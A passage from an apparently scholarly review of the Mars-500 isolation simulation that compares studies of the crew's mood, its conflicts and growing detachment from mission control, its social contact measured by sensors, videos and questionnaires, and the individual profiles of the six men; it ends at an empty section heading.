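The two teams nevertheless disagree about the third-quarter phenomenon. Wang and colleagues describe a stable first quarter, clear changes from around the midpoint, a peak in the third quarter or early in the fourth, and then a partial return to the starting level. They consider this pattern similar to the phenomenon. Basner and colleagues found no third-quarter effect in any of their psychological or behavioural measures.

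The mood questionnaire results conflict less than these conclusions suggest. Both teams used a version of the Profile of Mood States, and neither found a significant change in total mood disturbance over time. Wang and colleagues found that vigour varied significantly (P = 0.041), but no two sessions clearly differed. Their evidence for a slump therefore comes mostly from the blood samples, the picture ratings and the crew's own accounts. Basner and colleagues did not measure hormones and acknowledge that they may therefore have missed stress reactions.

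The crew's weekly scores were worse on some measures in the second half of the mission, with no clear recovery towards the end. Depressive symptoms fell only from 3.1 to 2.8 in the last quarter, and confusion kept rising. Vigour was lowest in the second quarter, before the supposed slump.

The number of sessions can explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues had only two per quarter, so a single bad day could change the shape of their curve. Vigour and total mood disturbance both reached their extreme values on day 366, but eight sessions are too few to show whether this was one bad week or the low point of several bad months. *Psychological monitoring in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* warns that periodic assessments can miss important fluctuations. Basner and colleagues had 18 or 19 forms per man in each quarter. Averaging that many forms gives much steadier results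 but could hide a slump of a few weeks.

A longer slump should have appeared in those averages. According to the crew's accounts, the hard period after the landing lasted four to five months, which would have filled most of the third quarter. Yet total mood disturbance was almost identical in the last three quarters. The weekly scales might still have missed a slump in some of the men, because someone who always answers zero can't show a decline. This is the best reason to also look at hormones and picture ratings, even though they are harder to interpret.

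The landing also complicates the comparison. The crew described two or three months of high spirits, then monotony and low mood, then an improvement as the landing approached, and then the longest bad period. The first of these two slumps matches the low vigour that Basner and colleagues reported in the second quarter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their stages generally match the crew's description only if the landing period is left out. Serotonin and norepinephrine also rose around the time of the landing, so part of what Wang and colleagues interpret as a change in adaptation may have been a response to an unusually busy month.

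Much of the crew's account comes from a log by the paper's first author, who was one of the six men. He could describe months that no outside researcher saw, but he was also a subject in his own study, and anyone who knows the theory and the mission's length may notice the slump he expects. He had already divided the simulation into five episodes from one crew member's point of view in a conference paper by Wang, Wu and colleagues, *The fluctuation of crew’s state and appearance in long-term isolation and confinement*. A later abstract by Wang, Jing and colleagues (2013), *the research on characteristics of mood state during 520 days isolation*, describes the crew's mood as generally stable, with negative emotions becoming more frequent over time, which sounds more like a gradual decline than a slump and a recovery.

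Studies of other isolated groups don't settle whether mood worsens in the third quarter of a mission. *Time-dependent mood fluctuations in Antarctic personnel* (2017), a meta-analysis of 21 studies with 1,826 participants, describes support for this theory as equivocal. In *What We Know About Team Dynamics for Long-Distance Space Missions*, a review that cites Wang and colleagues, three of seven teams reported more negative feelings in the third quarter. In *Independent and joint trajectories of depression and anxiety symptoms*, more than 70% of the Chinese sailors had symptoms that increased in the first half of a voyage and decreased in the second. Loneliness and conflict increased progressively over ten months at the Concordia station in Antarctica, according to *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*.

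The weekly Mars-500 scores are closer to the Concordia pattern, but the changes were small, and one man accounted for almost all of the rise in depressive symptoms. Even his symptoms eased only slightly in the last quarter, when the theory predicts a recovery.

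## Conflict and reduced communication with mission control

Crew members e and f, who gave the highest ratings of stress, also reported most of the crew's conflicts. The crew reported about five times as many conflicts with mission control as with one another. As the months passed, they told mission control less about their problems and made more decisions themselves. The Moscow researchers call this "detachment" and treat it largely as a warning sign, although some of their evidence suggests that the crew had learned to manage alone.

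### What the conflict questionnaire counted

Basner and colleagues wrote a short questionnaire for the study, and each man completed it one evening a week. He marked whether he currently had a conflict with a crewmate or mission control, and whether he had had one in the past seven days. If so, he marked whether it was resolved. He did not have to name the other person.

The team counted one conflict whenever a man marked either answer, so the totals are not counts of separate quarrels. A quarrel between two men counted as two conflicts if both reported it, and as four if both reported it again a week later. But a man who argued with mission control on three days in one week added only one conflict to the total.

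On the 444 forms, the men reported a conflict with mission control 41 times and with a crewmate 8 times. The eight reports could describe eight quarrels, or one that two men each reported for four weeks. Either way, the claim that the crew had no internal conflicts cannot be literally true.

Conflicts with mission control were most frequent around the simulated Mars landing. The paper's text gives 23 reports for the first half of the simulation and 12 for the second, six short of the total of 41. According to the graph's caption, the team treated the 30 days around the landing separately, so the other six reports must belong to that period. The table shows the counts as rates.

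| Period | Days | Reported conflicts with mission control | Reports per 30 days | Approximate share of weekly forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the landing period | 1–243 | 23 | 2.8 | 11% |
| Landing period | 244–273 | 6 | 6.0 | 23% |
| After the landing period | 274–520 | 12 | 1.5 | 6% |
| Whole simulation | 1–520 | 41 | 2.4 | 9% |

The rate of reported conflicts in the landing period was about twice the earlier rate and four times the later one, but it was based on only six reports. Each man completed only four or five forms in those 30 days, so at least two men must have reported conflicts. Two men annoyed about the same thing for three weeks could have produced the whole peak.

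The decline after the landing is also uncertain. Basner and colleagues do not report a significance test for it. If the 35 reports outside the landing period were independent, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 12 would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Repeated reports of the same quarrel would make such a split more likely.

Crew member e reported 51% of all conflicts, f reported 34%, and the other four men reported the remaining 15%. Frankness alone can't explain this, because e had a low social desirability score but f had a high one. Mission control directed all six men, yet the other four rarely reported a conflict with anyone. Either e and f had more disputes, or they counted as conflicts what the others would have called ordinary disagreements. It isn't possible to tell which from the questionnaire. Basner and colleagues found no sign of serious unresolved conflicts in the debriefing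 interviews or their other data.

### Recorded messages instead of telephone calls

The men could telephone mission control until the organisers introduced the delay. A crew diary, ESA's *Long trip without moving anywhere*, dates the end of direct conversation to 25 July 2010, day 53. This supports Basner and colleagues, who date the start of the delay to day 54, rather than Gushin and colleagues, who give day 35 in their 2012 paper.

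From then on, software delayed every written message, including e-mail. To replace the telephone, the organisers suggested that both sides record video messages with their laptop webcams. Gushin and colleagues report that video soon became the main channel. Recording a message was faster than writing one, and the sender could show an object instead of describing it. The two sides settled all important questions about supplies, schedules and experiments by video, then confirmed the decisions in writing. The men preferred e-mail for friends and family because it was more private and did not need a quick answer.

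Video also gave the men a way to express negative feelings to mission control. Near the maximum delay, a reply to an irritable remark could not arrive for almost 25 minutes, whereas a controller on the telephone could have answered within seconds. *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space*, a NASA report, notes that delays as short as 50 seconds harmed well-being, team cohesion and performance in earlier studies.

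### How the Moscow researchers analysed the messages

Researchers at IBMP, the Moscow institute that ran the simulation, studied the crew's relationship with mission control through content analysis of the messages. In this method, coders sort the statements in each message into fixed categories so that researchers can count, for example, how many problems a crew mentioned in a month.

*External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) describes the method in detail as used on a later crew, so the categories for Mars-500 may have been slightly different. The researchers used more than 20 categories. Some cover practical matters, such as problems, requests and shortage of time. Others cover ways of coping with stress, which the researchers sort by how well they serve communication. They class trust, humour, planning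 and taking responsibility as effective; mistrust, confrontation, sarcasm, avoidance and shifting responsibility to others as ineffective; and seeking support and submitting to others as in between.

If a crew member reports that a pump has failed again and asks for instructions, a coder would probably record one problem and one request. If he adds that he hopes someone will read his message this time, the coder has to decide whether that is humour, sarcasm or mistrust. Yusupova and Supolkina (2025) acknowledge in *Present-Day Russian Space Psychology* that the method takes a lot of work and needs several coders working in parallel to limit subjectivity. Supolkina and colleagues do not report how often their coders agreed.

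Most of the analysts also worked for the institute that ran mission control, so they were judging their own colleagues' relationship with the crew. At least in the later study, the coders left out private messages for ethical reasons, so the results describe only what people were willing to tell mission control officially.

### How detachment developed

Supolkina and colleagues wrote that detachment during Mars-500 began with delayed replies from mission control. A crew member who wanted the controllers to confirm his view could not get an immediate answer, so he had to guess what they thought. The controllers also had to guess what was happening inside the chamber. Both sides increasingly based their decisions on these guesses instead of current information, and both became less satisfied with the contact.

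Mistrust followed, and the crew reported fewer of its needs and problems and made more decisions based on its own knowledge, values and goals. Mission control then understood the situation less well, which sometimes prevented it from making effective decisions or giving practical advice. Poor advice presumably gave the men even less reason to ask for help. The researchers saw this pattern especially during and after the simulated loss of contact in the second half of the mission.

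The same paper also gives a more favourable explanation. Once they had settled in, the men realised they could solve new problems themselves without harming the mission protocol. A crew that reports fewer problems for this reason has become more competent, even if mission control knows less about it. Supolkina and colleagues think monotony, inactivity and nervous exhaustion strengthened the detachment, but the crew's weekly ratings show no rise in physical exhaustion.

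The term "detachment" comes from earlier work on space psychology, which links it partly to losing sight of the Earth. According to that work, detachment may lead to low morale and groupthink, the tendency of a close group to agree too readily. The Mars-500 crew had no outside view from the start, because the chamber had no windows, so losing sight of the Earth can hardly have caused detachment there. If detachment did occur, the communication delay, the isolation and the crew's growing experience must have been enough to produce it.

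There is little evidence for each step. Supolkina and colleagues give no monthly counts for Mars-500 and no example of a problem that the crew kept from mission control, and they say more research is needed because the sample was small. Their account plausibly explains how trust could break down, but they don't show that each step caused the next.

Basner and colleagues summarise a 2013 paper by Shved, Gushin and colleagues, which found that the crew contacted mission control more during the simulated landing and made more negative and critical statements. The crew therefore did not withdraw further every month. These findings agree with the peak in the conflict questionnaire, which is a useful check because the two teams used different methods.

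Neither result necessarily means that the relationship got worse during the landing. If the number of contacts doubled and each was as likely as before to cause a conflict, conflicts would also double, which is about the increase the questionnaire shows. Similarly, the men may have reported fewer conflicts in the quieter months afterwards because they got on better with mission control or because they had less contact with it. Separating these explanations would require dividing the conflicts in each period by the number of messages, but neither team has published monthly message counts.

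### A week without mission control

In late April 2011, the organisers cut off all contact for a week. According to ESA's *Total isolation for Mars500* (2011), the men planned their own days and organised their lives very well. The article compares the week to a holiday from tight control and notes that in earlier studies, a period of high autonomy was not always stressful and could be motivating.

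This sounds very different from the mistrust the Moscow group describes, but both accounts may be right. A crew could enjoy a week of freedom and then resent having to follow instructions again. Mission control had also simulated a communication fault a week before the drill, so the Moscow researchers' description of the loss of contact may cover both events. The ESA article is a public news item that gives no measurements of mood or performance. It appeared within two weeks of the blackout, too early to cover any longer-term effect on trust.

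At least one of the men also found the silence unsettling. In one of his first tweets afterwards, he asked, "What if we came back online and there was no one outside?" He also wondered how 500 days of total isolation would feel, and said he wouldn't advise it.

The blackout also slightly affects the conflict counts, because the men could hardly have started a new quarrel with mission control while they had no contact with it. But the blackout took up only one of the about 35 weeks after the landing period, so it can't explain why the conflict rate was half what it had been before.

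### SIRIUS-19

The 120-day SIRIUS-19 experiment, which simulated a mission to the Moon in the same chambers in 2019, is the best test of whether other crews behave in the same way. It had a crew of three Russian women, one Russian man and two American men. They could telephone mission control in the first and last ten days, but for most of the time in between, communication was delayed by five minutes each way.

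In the first ten days, Supolkina and colleagues recorded 320 telephone calls totaling 11 hours. In the last ten days, they recorded about a tenth as many, with 34 calls totaling 1 hour 17 minutes. The average call lasted just over two minutes in both periods. Some decline was to be expected because a new crew has to learn how everything works. By the end, the participants had also been relying on video for more than three months and may have kept the habit.

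The crew sent 2,399 video messages during the mission, averaging about a minute each. The weekly number fell from 200 in the first week to between 115 and 120 in the last weeks. This probably understates the change, because the totals include recordings for the morning and evening planning conferences. If all six people made both recordings every day, these came to 84 a week, and the number of other messages fell by about 70%, from 116 a week to between 31 and 36.

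The crew also mentioned problems, requests and time significantly less often as the mission went on. Contact increased only during the simulated Moon landing, in weeks nine and ten. Both the general decline and the increase at the landing match the findings from Mars-500, which makes it less likely that the Mars-500 pattern came from the personalities of its six crew members. However, the same institute designed both missions and analysed both sets of messages.

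The researchers also looked for signs of strain when the delay began. The participants' voices rose in pitch between days 8 and 12, which the researchers connect with the loss of direct contact on day 11. But the rise started three days before the delay, so something else must have started it, unless the crew was already anxious about the change.

In SIRIUS-19, only participants with low anxiety made requests, critical remarks and constructive suggestions, while those with moderate anxiety made more statements about controlling themselves. Criticism of mission control was therefore not necessarily a sign of distress. This is only a hint, since there were just six participants, but it contrasts with Mars-500, where the two most stressed men reported most of the conflicts. An anxious person may feel in conflict with mission control without openly criticising it.

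### Later SIRIUS missions

Two longer missions followed, but their published results add little so far. In *Dynamics of the Crew-MCC Communication in Isolation Studies*, Supolkina, Shved and colleagues (2024) compared SIRIUS-19 with the 240-day SIRIUS-21. They confirm in their summary that a crew's workload affects how it communicates with mission control, and they also name mission length, training and cohesion as influences. They give no figures there and do not say whether SIRIUS-21 showed the same decline in reported problems.

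SIRIUS-21 is hard to compare with Mars-500 because it lost a crew member on day 32. DeChurch (2023) reports that this loss was associated with weaker relationships and with subgroups that lasted for the rest of the mission. The isolated crew had stronger motivating relationships than either of two non-isolated teams in the same study, but its members also hindered one another more, so isolation can apparently have both effects.

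The 366-day SIRIUS-23, the longest mission of the series, ended in November 2024. Its programme included automated analysis of the crew's communication for signs of stress or conflict. *A year in isolation*, a news report on the mission, says the organisers expected journal articles by the end of 2025. Yusupova and Supolkina's 2025 article reports that the mission finished successfully but contains no results on communication. SIRIUS-23 could be a much better test than SIRIUS-19 of whether detachment continues to grow after the first few months.

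### Displaced blame, real faults or healthy autonomy

People confined together have good reason to direct their anger at outsiders, because they have to go on living with any crewmate they quarrel with but see controllers only in recorded messages. Space psychologists call this displacement. It would explain why the men reported so many more conflicts with mission control than with one another, and it could also explain why the two most stressed men reported most of the conflicts.

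However, disputes with mission control may have caused some of the stress, or both may have come from poor sleep or low mood. Basner and colleagues collected weekly stress ratings and conflict reports from each man, so they could check whether he reported more conflicts with mission control after stressful weeks. They have not published such an analysis.

Another Moscow study offers partial support. In *Interpersonal perception and communication of the ISS crew with Mission Control Center*, Gushin, Vinokhodova and colleagues (2014) had the Mars-500 crews rate their communication twice a month during the 105-day and 520-day confinements. The crews rated contact with mission control much lower than contact with each other, in both amount and quality. Their attitudes to mission control also changed as relations within the crew worsened, which would be expected if crews direct internal tension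 at outsiders. But a tiring period could also have damaged both relationships separately, and if displacement had fully protected the crew, its internal relations should have stayed good.

Personality probably also influenced how the men dealt with mission control. Kuznetsova, Gushchin and colleagues (2017), in *Interpersonal Interaction under the Conditions of High Autonomy in Interplanetary Mission Simulation*, examined how psychological stability and standing in the group affected how the men communicated. According to Supolkina and colleagues, men with low anxiety became better at regulating their emotions in a positive way during the simulation, while more anxious men showed the opposite trend.

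The men may also have had justified complaints. Mission control set their tasks, staged emergencies and answered late. Grace's 2023 MIT thesis, *Investigating the Impact of Communication Delay on Mission Control*, reviewed studies of space station crews and of simulations lasting up to 520 days. It found that delays made it harder for controllers to understand what a crew needed, so their support became inconsistent and crews relied on it less. On this view, turning away from mission control is a sensible response to poor support, and misdirected anger isn't needed to explain it.

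The communication delay explains the crew's growing independence better than it explains the conflicts. The delay was longest on day 351, but the men reported conflicts only half as often after the landing period as before it. Workload fits the timing of the conflicts better, since the men rated it highest in the first quarter and the landing brought a burst of new tasks. Conflict may have depended mainly on how much mission control asked the crew to do.

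The strongest evidence for healthy autonomy comes from the 105-day confinement in 2009. In *High versus Low Crewmember Autonomy during a 105-day Mars Simulation Mission*, Kanas, Harris and colleagues (2010) studied the six men and 18 people who monitored them from outside. For the first ten weeks, mission control planned the crew's work and communicated without delay. For the last five, the crew planned its own work and communicated with a 40-minute delay. During those five weeks, the crew reported better mood and more self-direction, met the mission's goals and performed about as well as before. The outside monitors became more anxious and less sure of their role.

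The crew's mood may have improved for another reason, since the period of autonomy came at the end of the confinement, when the men could look forward to getting out. The changes also varied by nationality, with the two Europeans reporting a greater increase in unpleasant moods than the four Russians, whose work pressure rose more. But the prospect of release can't explain why the controllers, who were not confined, became more anxious. Their anxiety suggests that when people outside describe a problem in the crew, part of it may be mission control's difficulty in adjusting to a smaller role.

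Much of the decline in messages probably reflects healthy autonomy, since the SIRIUS-19 crew also needed less help as it gained experience. Autonomy does not explain the mistrust that the Moscow group describes, however, and a crew that manages well alone can still leave mission control without information it needs. Because the Mars-500 crew was in a building in Moscow, controllers could have opened the hatch if the men had misjudged a problem. On a real flight to Mars, controllers would depend on the crew to report the problem in time.

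## Relations among the six men

The men reported far fewer conflicts with one another than with mission control, but they spent less time together as the months passed. The crew said that after the simulated landing, most of them lost interest in talking and kept to their cabins. Research teams tracked these changes with radio sensors, breakfast videos, monthly questions about preferred companions and a questionnaire on personal values. The results agree only loosely, partly because a man can sit near someone without talking to him, or talk to someone he does not much like.

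### Time spent near one another

Every Tuesday and Friday from day 15, each man carried a 70-gram radio sensor, usually in his trouser pocket. Every five seconds it registered which other sensors were within range, up to about five metres. Johannes and colleagues added up the time that each pair of men spent near each other and combined the results in a "crew relation time index":

$$\text{CRTI} = \frac{\sum t_{XY}}{T \times N(N-1)/2}$$

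Here t_XY is the time men X and Y spent together, T is the length of the recording, and N is the number of men. Six men form 15 pairs. The index is 1 if all six stayed together for the whole recording and 0 if no two ever met.

Large gatherings raise the index much more than small ones. Suppose a recording lasts ten hours. If all six men share a table for one hour, they accumulate 15 pair-hours out of a possible 150, for an index of 0.10. If they spend that hour as three pairs in separate rooms, they accumulate only 3 pair-hours, for an index of 0.02, although nobody is alone in either case.

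The sensors worked well when charged. Any two gave matching readings 91% of the time on whether they were near each other. On day 475, the researchers compared surveillance video with readings from six more sensors fixed in the main rooms, which had detected the men correctly in 261 of 272 cases. But only 89 of the 132 planned days produced complete data, mainly because the batteries were not recharged properly.

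The index fell over those 89 days (P = 0.001), but a straight-line decline accounts for only 14% of its day-to-day variation (R² = 0.141). The published slope is standardised, so it measures how consistent the decline was, not how many minutes of company the men lost.

The men mostly spent time together in pairs. Some pairs recurred throughout the simulation, though none was constant. Groups of three or four were much rarer and occurred mainly in the first half. The loss of these larger groups could account for much of the fall in the index because of how it is calculated, even if each man still saw his usual companion as often as before. Johannes and colleagues connect the decline with the crew's hypokinesis, which is plausible, since men who rest more in their cabins meet less often. Crew member b's drifting sleep schedule must also have kept him away from the others on some afternoons.

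The sensor index leaves out part of the time when the men were most likely to choose their company. According to the surveillance video, socializing began in the afternoon and was still increasing when the day's recording stopped. The index may also have counted two men lying alone in neighbouring cabins as together, because their sensors may have been close enough to register contact. The video check excluded the cabins for privacy, so it could not test for this error.

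Johannes and colleagues also tested whether the three Russians kept apart from the other three men. They ran the same statistical model twice on the data from day 15. One run found a very highly significant difference, and the other found no significant difference (P = 0.405). The researchers attribute the conflicting results to the small crew or a poorly chosen setting in the model. The sensor study therefore provides no usable evidence on national cliques.

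### Behaviour at breakfast

Carole Tafforin, who heads the French research group Ethospace, studied the crew with the methods of ethology, the science of animal behaviour. She scored each man's behaviour in videos of breakfast. *Confinement vs. Isolation as Analogue Environments for Mars Missions* (Tafforin, 2015) describes the categories. "Visual interactions" are looks directed at a crewmate, "body interactions" are touches, and "object interactions" include handing someone a spoon. Facial expressions such as smiles and laughs count as signs of well-being. "Collateral acts", small movements with no obvious purpose such as scratching one's nose, count as signs of stress.

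That paper compares the crew's first 145 days with a summer on the *Tara*, a schooner that drifted through the Arctic locked in the ice. For each crew, Tafforin scored the men's behavior during 15 minutes of a meal on each of ten days. The Mars-500 men made more stress gestures, about one every two minutes, and spent less time looking at one another. The two crews smiled and laughed about equally often. Tafforin concludes that confinement is more stressful than isolation in the open.

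The comparison is flawed because the *Tara* videos show the evening meal and the Mars-500 videos show breakfast. Tafforin did not have permission to film the Mars-500 crew in the evening. Men who have just got up may well rub their eyes more and look at one another less.

Later crews in the same Moscow chambers make a fairer comparison because Ethospace filmed them at breakfast too. *A Diversity–Distraction–Dependency System as a Positive Human Factor in Crews’ Interplanetary Missions* (2024) reports that stress gestures made up 13% of all scored behaviour in Mars-500, 10% in the 120-day SIRIUS-19 and 7% in the 240-day SIRIUS-21. Smiles and other facial expressions made up 18%, 26% and 24%, respectively. The paper attributes the stress gestures in Mars-500 to the mission's length and the scarcity of smiles to its all-male crew. But Mars-500 was both the longest mission and the only one without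 women, so comparing these three crews cannot separate the two causes. Length alone also does not explain why stress gestures made up a smaller share of behaviour in the 240-day mission than in the 120-day one.

Over the 520 days, the men showed a limited range of behaviour at the table. Tafforin (2012), in *The Mars-500 crew in daily life activities*, found that it consisted mostly of individual movements and looks, with many stress gestures. She also found that the men's use of a common non-native language increased slightly and that their behaviour changed in cycles, which she regards as a normal form of adaptation.

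The breakfast videos and the sensor data were only weakly correlated. On days when the index was higher, the men tended to interact more often at breakfast (a correlation of 0.32) and for longer (0.23). Even at 0.32, one measure accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. The link was weaker for individual men. It was significant for a, c and d, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.17, and absent for b, e and f.

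The P values make these links look more certain than they are. The teams recorded on different schedules, so Johannes and colleagues estimated values for the days between measurements, which turned a few dozen breakfasts into hundreds of data points. The two methods may never have covered the same day. Tafforin and Johannes (2013), in *Complementary approaches to assess the crewmembers' behavioral profiles during Mars-500 experiment*, place the breakfast videos on Tuesdays, when the men wore the sensors, but Tafforin's 2015 paper places them on Thursdays, when the men did not.

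### Preferred companions

Alla Vinokhodova of IBMP and her colleagues asked each man once a month which crewmates he would choose for his next mission and which for his next holiday. The first question is about trust at work and the second about friendship, so a man's answers could differ.

To compare the answers with the sensor data, Johannes and colleagues gave two points to each man's first choice and one to his second. They also gave two points to the crewmate he had spent most time near and one to the next. Over the full recording day, the two sets of scores were unrelated. The team then limited the sensor data to afternoons, and to periods when the wrist actigraphs showed that the men were active. After that, 37 of 152 correlations were significant, compared with about eight expected by chance. This is some evidence that the men spent their free time with people they liked. But the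 team narrowed the data only after the first comparison found no relationship, and it compared each month's answers with several sensor days, so the 152 tests overlap. The crew's choices over the whole simulation did not follow the index at all.

*Correlation of etho-social and psycho-social data from "Mars-500" interplanetary simulation* links the monthly choices to the videos. The men their crewmates preferred, whether for work or for leisure, talked more and had livelier faces. Anxious men talked less, and fewer crewmates wanted to spend leisure time with them. Their anxiety could have put crewmates off, or being left out could have made them anxious. The study measured anxiety with the colour-choice test, whose validity psychologists dispute.

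Two days after the hatch opened, Basner and colleagues asked each man to name the two crewmates he had communicated with most. The men named d and c most often, the two who showed neither disturbed behaviour nor distress. Only one man named f, and nobody named a.

Basner and colleagues think that a and b were named less often partly because they slept while others were awake. This explains b better than a. Nobody named a, even though his sleep schedule differed from the others' much less than b's did. Limiting each man to two names also exaggerates the differences. Even if a had been everyone's third most frequent companion, nobody would have named him.

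The sensor results suggest that a was not shunned. Johannes and colleagues mention a and d, along with c and d, as two of the stronger pairs in their daily graphs. So a apparently spent a good deal of time near d, the most popular man in the crew, though d named two others. The two may have worked side by side without saying much, or d may have kept company with more men than the two he could name.

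Company may have helped c and d stay well, but it is just as likely that they had company because cheerful men who sleep at normal hours are easier to spend time with. Crew member a fits neither explanation if his reports are honest, because he was nobody's main companion and still reported no stress and almost no unhappiness.

### Values and groupthink

Gro Sandal, a psychologist at the University of Bergen, studied whether the men's values changed and whether differences in values caused friction. *Personal values and crew compatibility* (Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver, 2011) explains her questionnaire, which begins with short portraits of 21 people, such as a man who likes to think up new ideas and do things in his own way. The crew member rates how much he resembles each person, from 1 to 6, and his ratings show how much he cares about ten values. These include achievement, tradition,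 stimulation (novelty and excitement), self-direction (independent thought and action) and benevolence (concern for the welfare of people one sees often, which in a sealed chamber means crewmates). He then rates how much the crew differs on nine of the values and how much tension each difference causes.

The last two parts relate to groupthink, the tendency to agree too readily. To detect it, Sandal looked at whether crew members came to see one another as more alike and blamed less of their tension on their differences.

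Neither sign appeared in the 105-day confinement, which had a different crew. Those men saw one another as increasingly different. They also blamed more tension on differences in tradition, benevolence and hedonism (the value placed on pleasure). Much of the trouble was over food. Two men disliked the fixed diet and lost a lot of weight. When mission control gave them extra food, they tried to eat apart because the others watched them "with hungry eyes". In the interviews, the men described three pairs of close companions, two of which were between men of different nationalities.

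Both signs appeared in the 520-day crew, according to Sandal's conference paper *"Groupthink" on a mission to MARS*. The men increasingly saw one another as alike in most values, and most differences became less important as sources of tension, though individual answers varied widely. The men were also very reluctant to express negative feelings towards one another, and became more so towards the end.

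In a later journal article, *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars*, Sandal and Bye (2015) conclude that the crew became less cohesive. They found that the men came to care less about benevolence, tradition and stimulation and more about self-direction. The men also blamed more tension on differences in benevolence. According to interviews after the simulation, the men organised social events to fight monotony, but several of them had low mood and little energy in the last quarter.

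The two accounts can both be true. Tension may have declined in general, with benevolence as the exception. That exception is important because benevolence concerns how much the men looked after one another. They could have come to see their crewmates as similar and still have cared less about them. Sandal, Smith and colleagues (2019) report in *Personal values and crew dynamics during long duration space missions* that benevolence also declined in the 105-day crew and among 12 cosmonauts on the International Space Station. Self-direction rose in the two simulations but not in orbit.

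These findings do not demonstrate groupthink in the usual sense of a group making bad decisions. To find it, researchers would need to watch the crew settle a difficult question and see whether anyone suppressed an objection. Sandal's questionnaire measured how the men saw one another, and men who have lived together for a year may seem alike simply because they know one another well. The growing reluctance to express negative feelings is more worrying, because a man who avoids annoying his crewmates may also avoid telling them they are wrong.

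### Months spent in the cabins

The fullest description of the withdrawal is in the crew member's log that Wang and colleagues used. After the landing, the men had nothing new to look forward to and realised that almost half the time remained. They found it hard to calm down and sleep, and they spent less time together outside work. Most lost interest in communicating and shut themselves in their cabins, and even new mail hardly excited them. This period lasted four to five months and would have ended around day 390 to 420.

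With two or three months left, the men began to talk and relax together more often. They also became more irritable. New requests from outside made them impatient, and they disagreed more with one another and with mission control.

The sensor data support the general decline in time spent together, but not this timetable. If the men had withdrawn for several months and then reconnected, the index should have dipped after the landing and recovered before the end. Johannes and colleagues report that on day 470 it fell to its lowest point in more than 100 days, although by the crew's account the men were already seeing more of each other by then. The index rose again afterwards. One low day is weak evidence, and the sensors may have missed renewed contact in the evenings. Still, the log may make the stages look more clear-cut than they were.

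Diego Urbina and Romain Charles, the two crew members ESA selected, also published a personal account of the mission in a space journal in 2014. Such accounts can include things that no instrument measured, but nobody can match them to the anonymous letters assigned to the crew members. A man writing under his own name about colleagues he may work with again also has good reason to be discreet.

### The claim that there were no conflicts

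The men's weekly forms include eight reports of interpersonal conflict, which contradict the official account that none occurred. Basner and colleagues say more carefully that they found no sign of "serious unresolved conflicts", which is compatible with the eight reports if those conflicts were minor or settled.

The eight reports may also understate the friction. A man who silently resented a crewmate might not have called it a conflict, and Sandal's results suggest that such resentment was common. According to the log, disagreements also became more frequent in the last months. The crew seems to have disagreed but avoided open quarrels.

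### Withdrawal as a way of keeping the peace

Staying in one's cabin is an effective way to avoid a quarrel in a chamber that nobody can leave without ending his part in the mission. In an earlier IBMP simulation, which began in 1999, one member of an international crew left on day 63, probably because of a conflict between crew members at a New Year's celebration. Unlike the Mars-500 crew, that crew had not trained together beforehand, so withdrawal alone does not explain the difference in outcome. But several men in the 105-day crew said they had deliberately avoided confrontations, and the 520-day crew's reluctance to express negative feelings looks like the same policy. Disagreements also increased when the men began spending time together again, which fits the idea that withdrawal had helped prevent quarrels.

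The men also lost interest in their mail, which tact does not explain, because letters from home could not start a quarrel with a crewmate. The broader loss of interest, together with the trouble sleeping, looks more like low mood. The men probably began to withdraw in reaction to monotony, and their withdrawal helped prevent quarrels as a side effect.

The withdrawal did no lasting damage to the crew's ability to live together. The men resumed their social life without outside help, and all six finished. The risk was to individuals, because when everyone keeps to his cabin, nobody is likely to notice that one man has stopped coping. The two most strained men, e and f, were not among those whom crewmates named most often. But a man who chooses solitude may also be content with it. Researchers could still compare the sensor data with the weekly mood ratings to check whether each man felt better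 or worse when he spent more time alone.

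## How stable the differences between the men were

Most of the differences between the six men lasted for months. Basner and colleagues conclude that the great majority of the reactions they observed, good and bad, were "phenotypic", meaning they came from each man's lasting characteristics. If so, a space agency could learn in advance who will cope. The measurements are good evidence that the men differed from one another for much of the 520 days, but much weaker evidence that each man would react the same way in another chamber with other people.

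### Six profiles

The table gives averages for the whole simulation. Mood disturbance and stress run from 0 to 100, and higher scores are worse. The last column comes from the interviews held after the hatch opened.

| Crew member | Sleep pattern | Sleep (hours a day, uncorrected) | Errors per attention test | Total mood disturbance | Stress | Share of conflict reports | Named as a main companion |
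|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Nights, plus growing daytime sleep | 7.94 | 0.47 | 9.7 | 0.0 | Part of 15% | By nobody |
| b | Cycle of almost 25 hours | 7.55 | 0.36 | 10.1 | 0.3 | Part of 15% | Less often than c and d |
| c | Regular nights | 7.25 | 0.65 | 5.3 | 21.5 | Part of 15% | One of the two named most |
| d | Regular nights | 7.79 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 1.1 | Part of 15% | One of the two named most |
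| e | Regular nights, growing longer | 7.26 | 1.34 | 19.6 | 31.1 | 51% | Less often than c and d |
| f | Short nights with insomnia | 6.54 | 5.59 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 34% | By one man |

The men rank differently on different measures, so any judgment of who coped well depends on which measures are used. Crew member b made the fewest errors although his sleep times drifted around the clock, and crew member e slept as long as c but felt much worse.

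### Crew members c and d

Basner and colleagues found two men free of disturbed behaviour and distress, and one of them, d, fits that description on almost every measure. While awake he was 1.85 times as active as the rest of the crew and spent very little time resting, yet he averaged 7.79 hours of sleep, the second most. He gave the best ratings for sleep quality, which improved from 12.6 in the first quarter of the simulation to 1.7 in the last, on a scale from 0 (good) to 100 (poor). He also reported the least tiredness and physical exhaustion. His alertness was good but not outstanding, since only e and f made more errors.

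The most active man in the crew also gave the lowest workload ratings, averaging 18.5 out of 100. Perhaps he had fewer duties, or the same duties felt lighter to him.

Crew member c is less clear-cut. He had the highest vigour score in the crew (77.0), hardly any mood disturbance and a regular night's sleep. But his tiredness rating of 41.8 did not differ significantly from those of e and f. He rated his mental fatigue at 31.8 and his stress at 21.5, whereas a, b and d stayed below 2 on both scales. He also felt slightly sicker than f. Basner and colleagues describe his ratings as a "mixed pattern", which is hard to reconcile with their statement that he showed no distress.

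They also write that c and d were the only men whose sleep did not change in duration, timing or quality. But both slept a little longer in the last quarter than in the first, c by 14 minutes a day and d by 23, though these increases were small compared with those of roughly an hour or more for a, b and e. The case for c rests mainly on his behavior, since he slept at normal hours, stayed alert and spent time with the others. Only d also reported feeling well on every scale.

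### What the intraclass correlation measures

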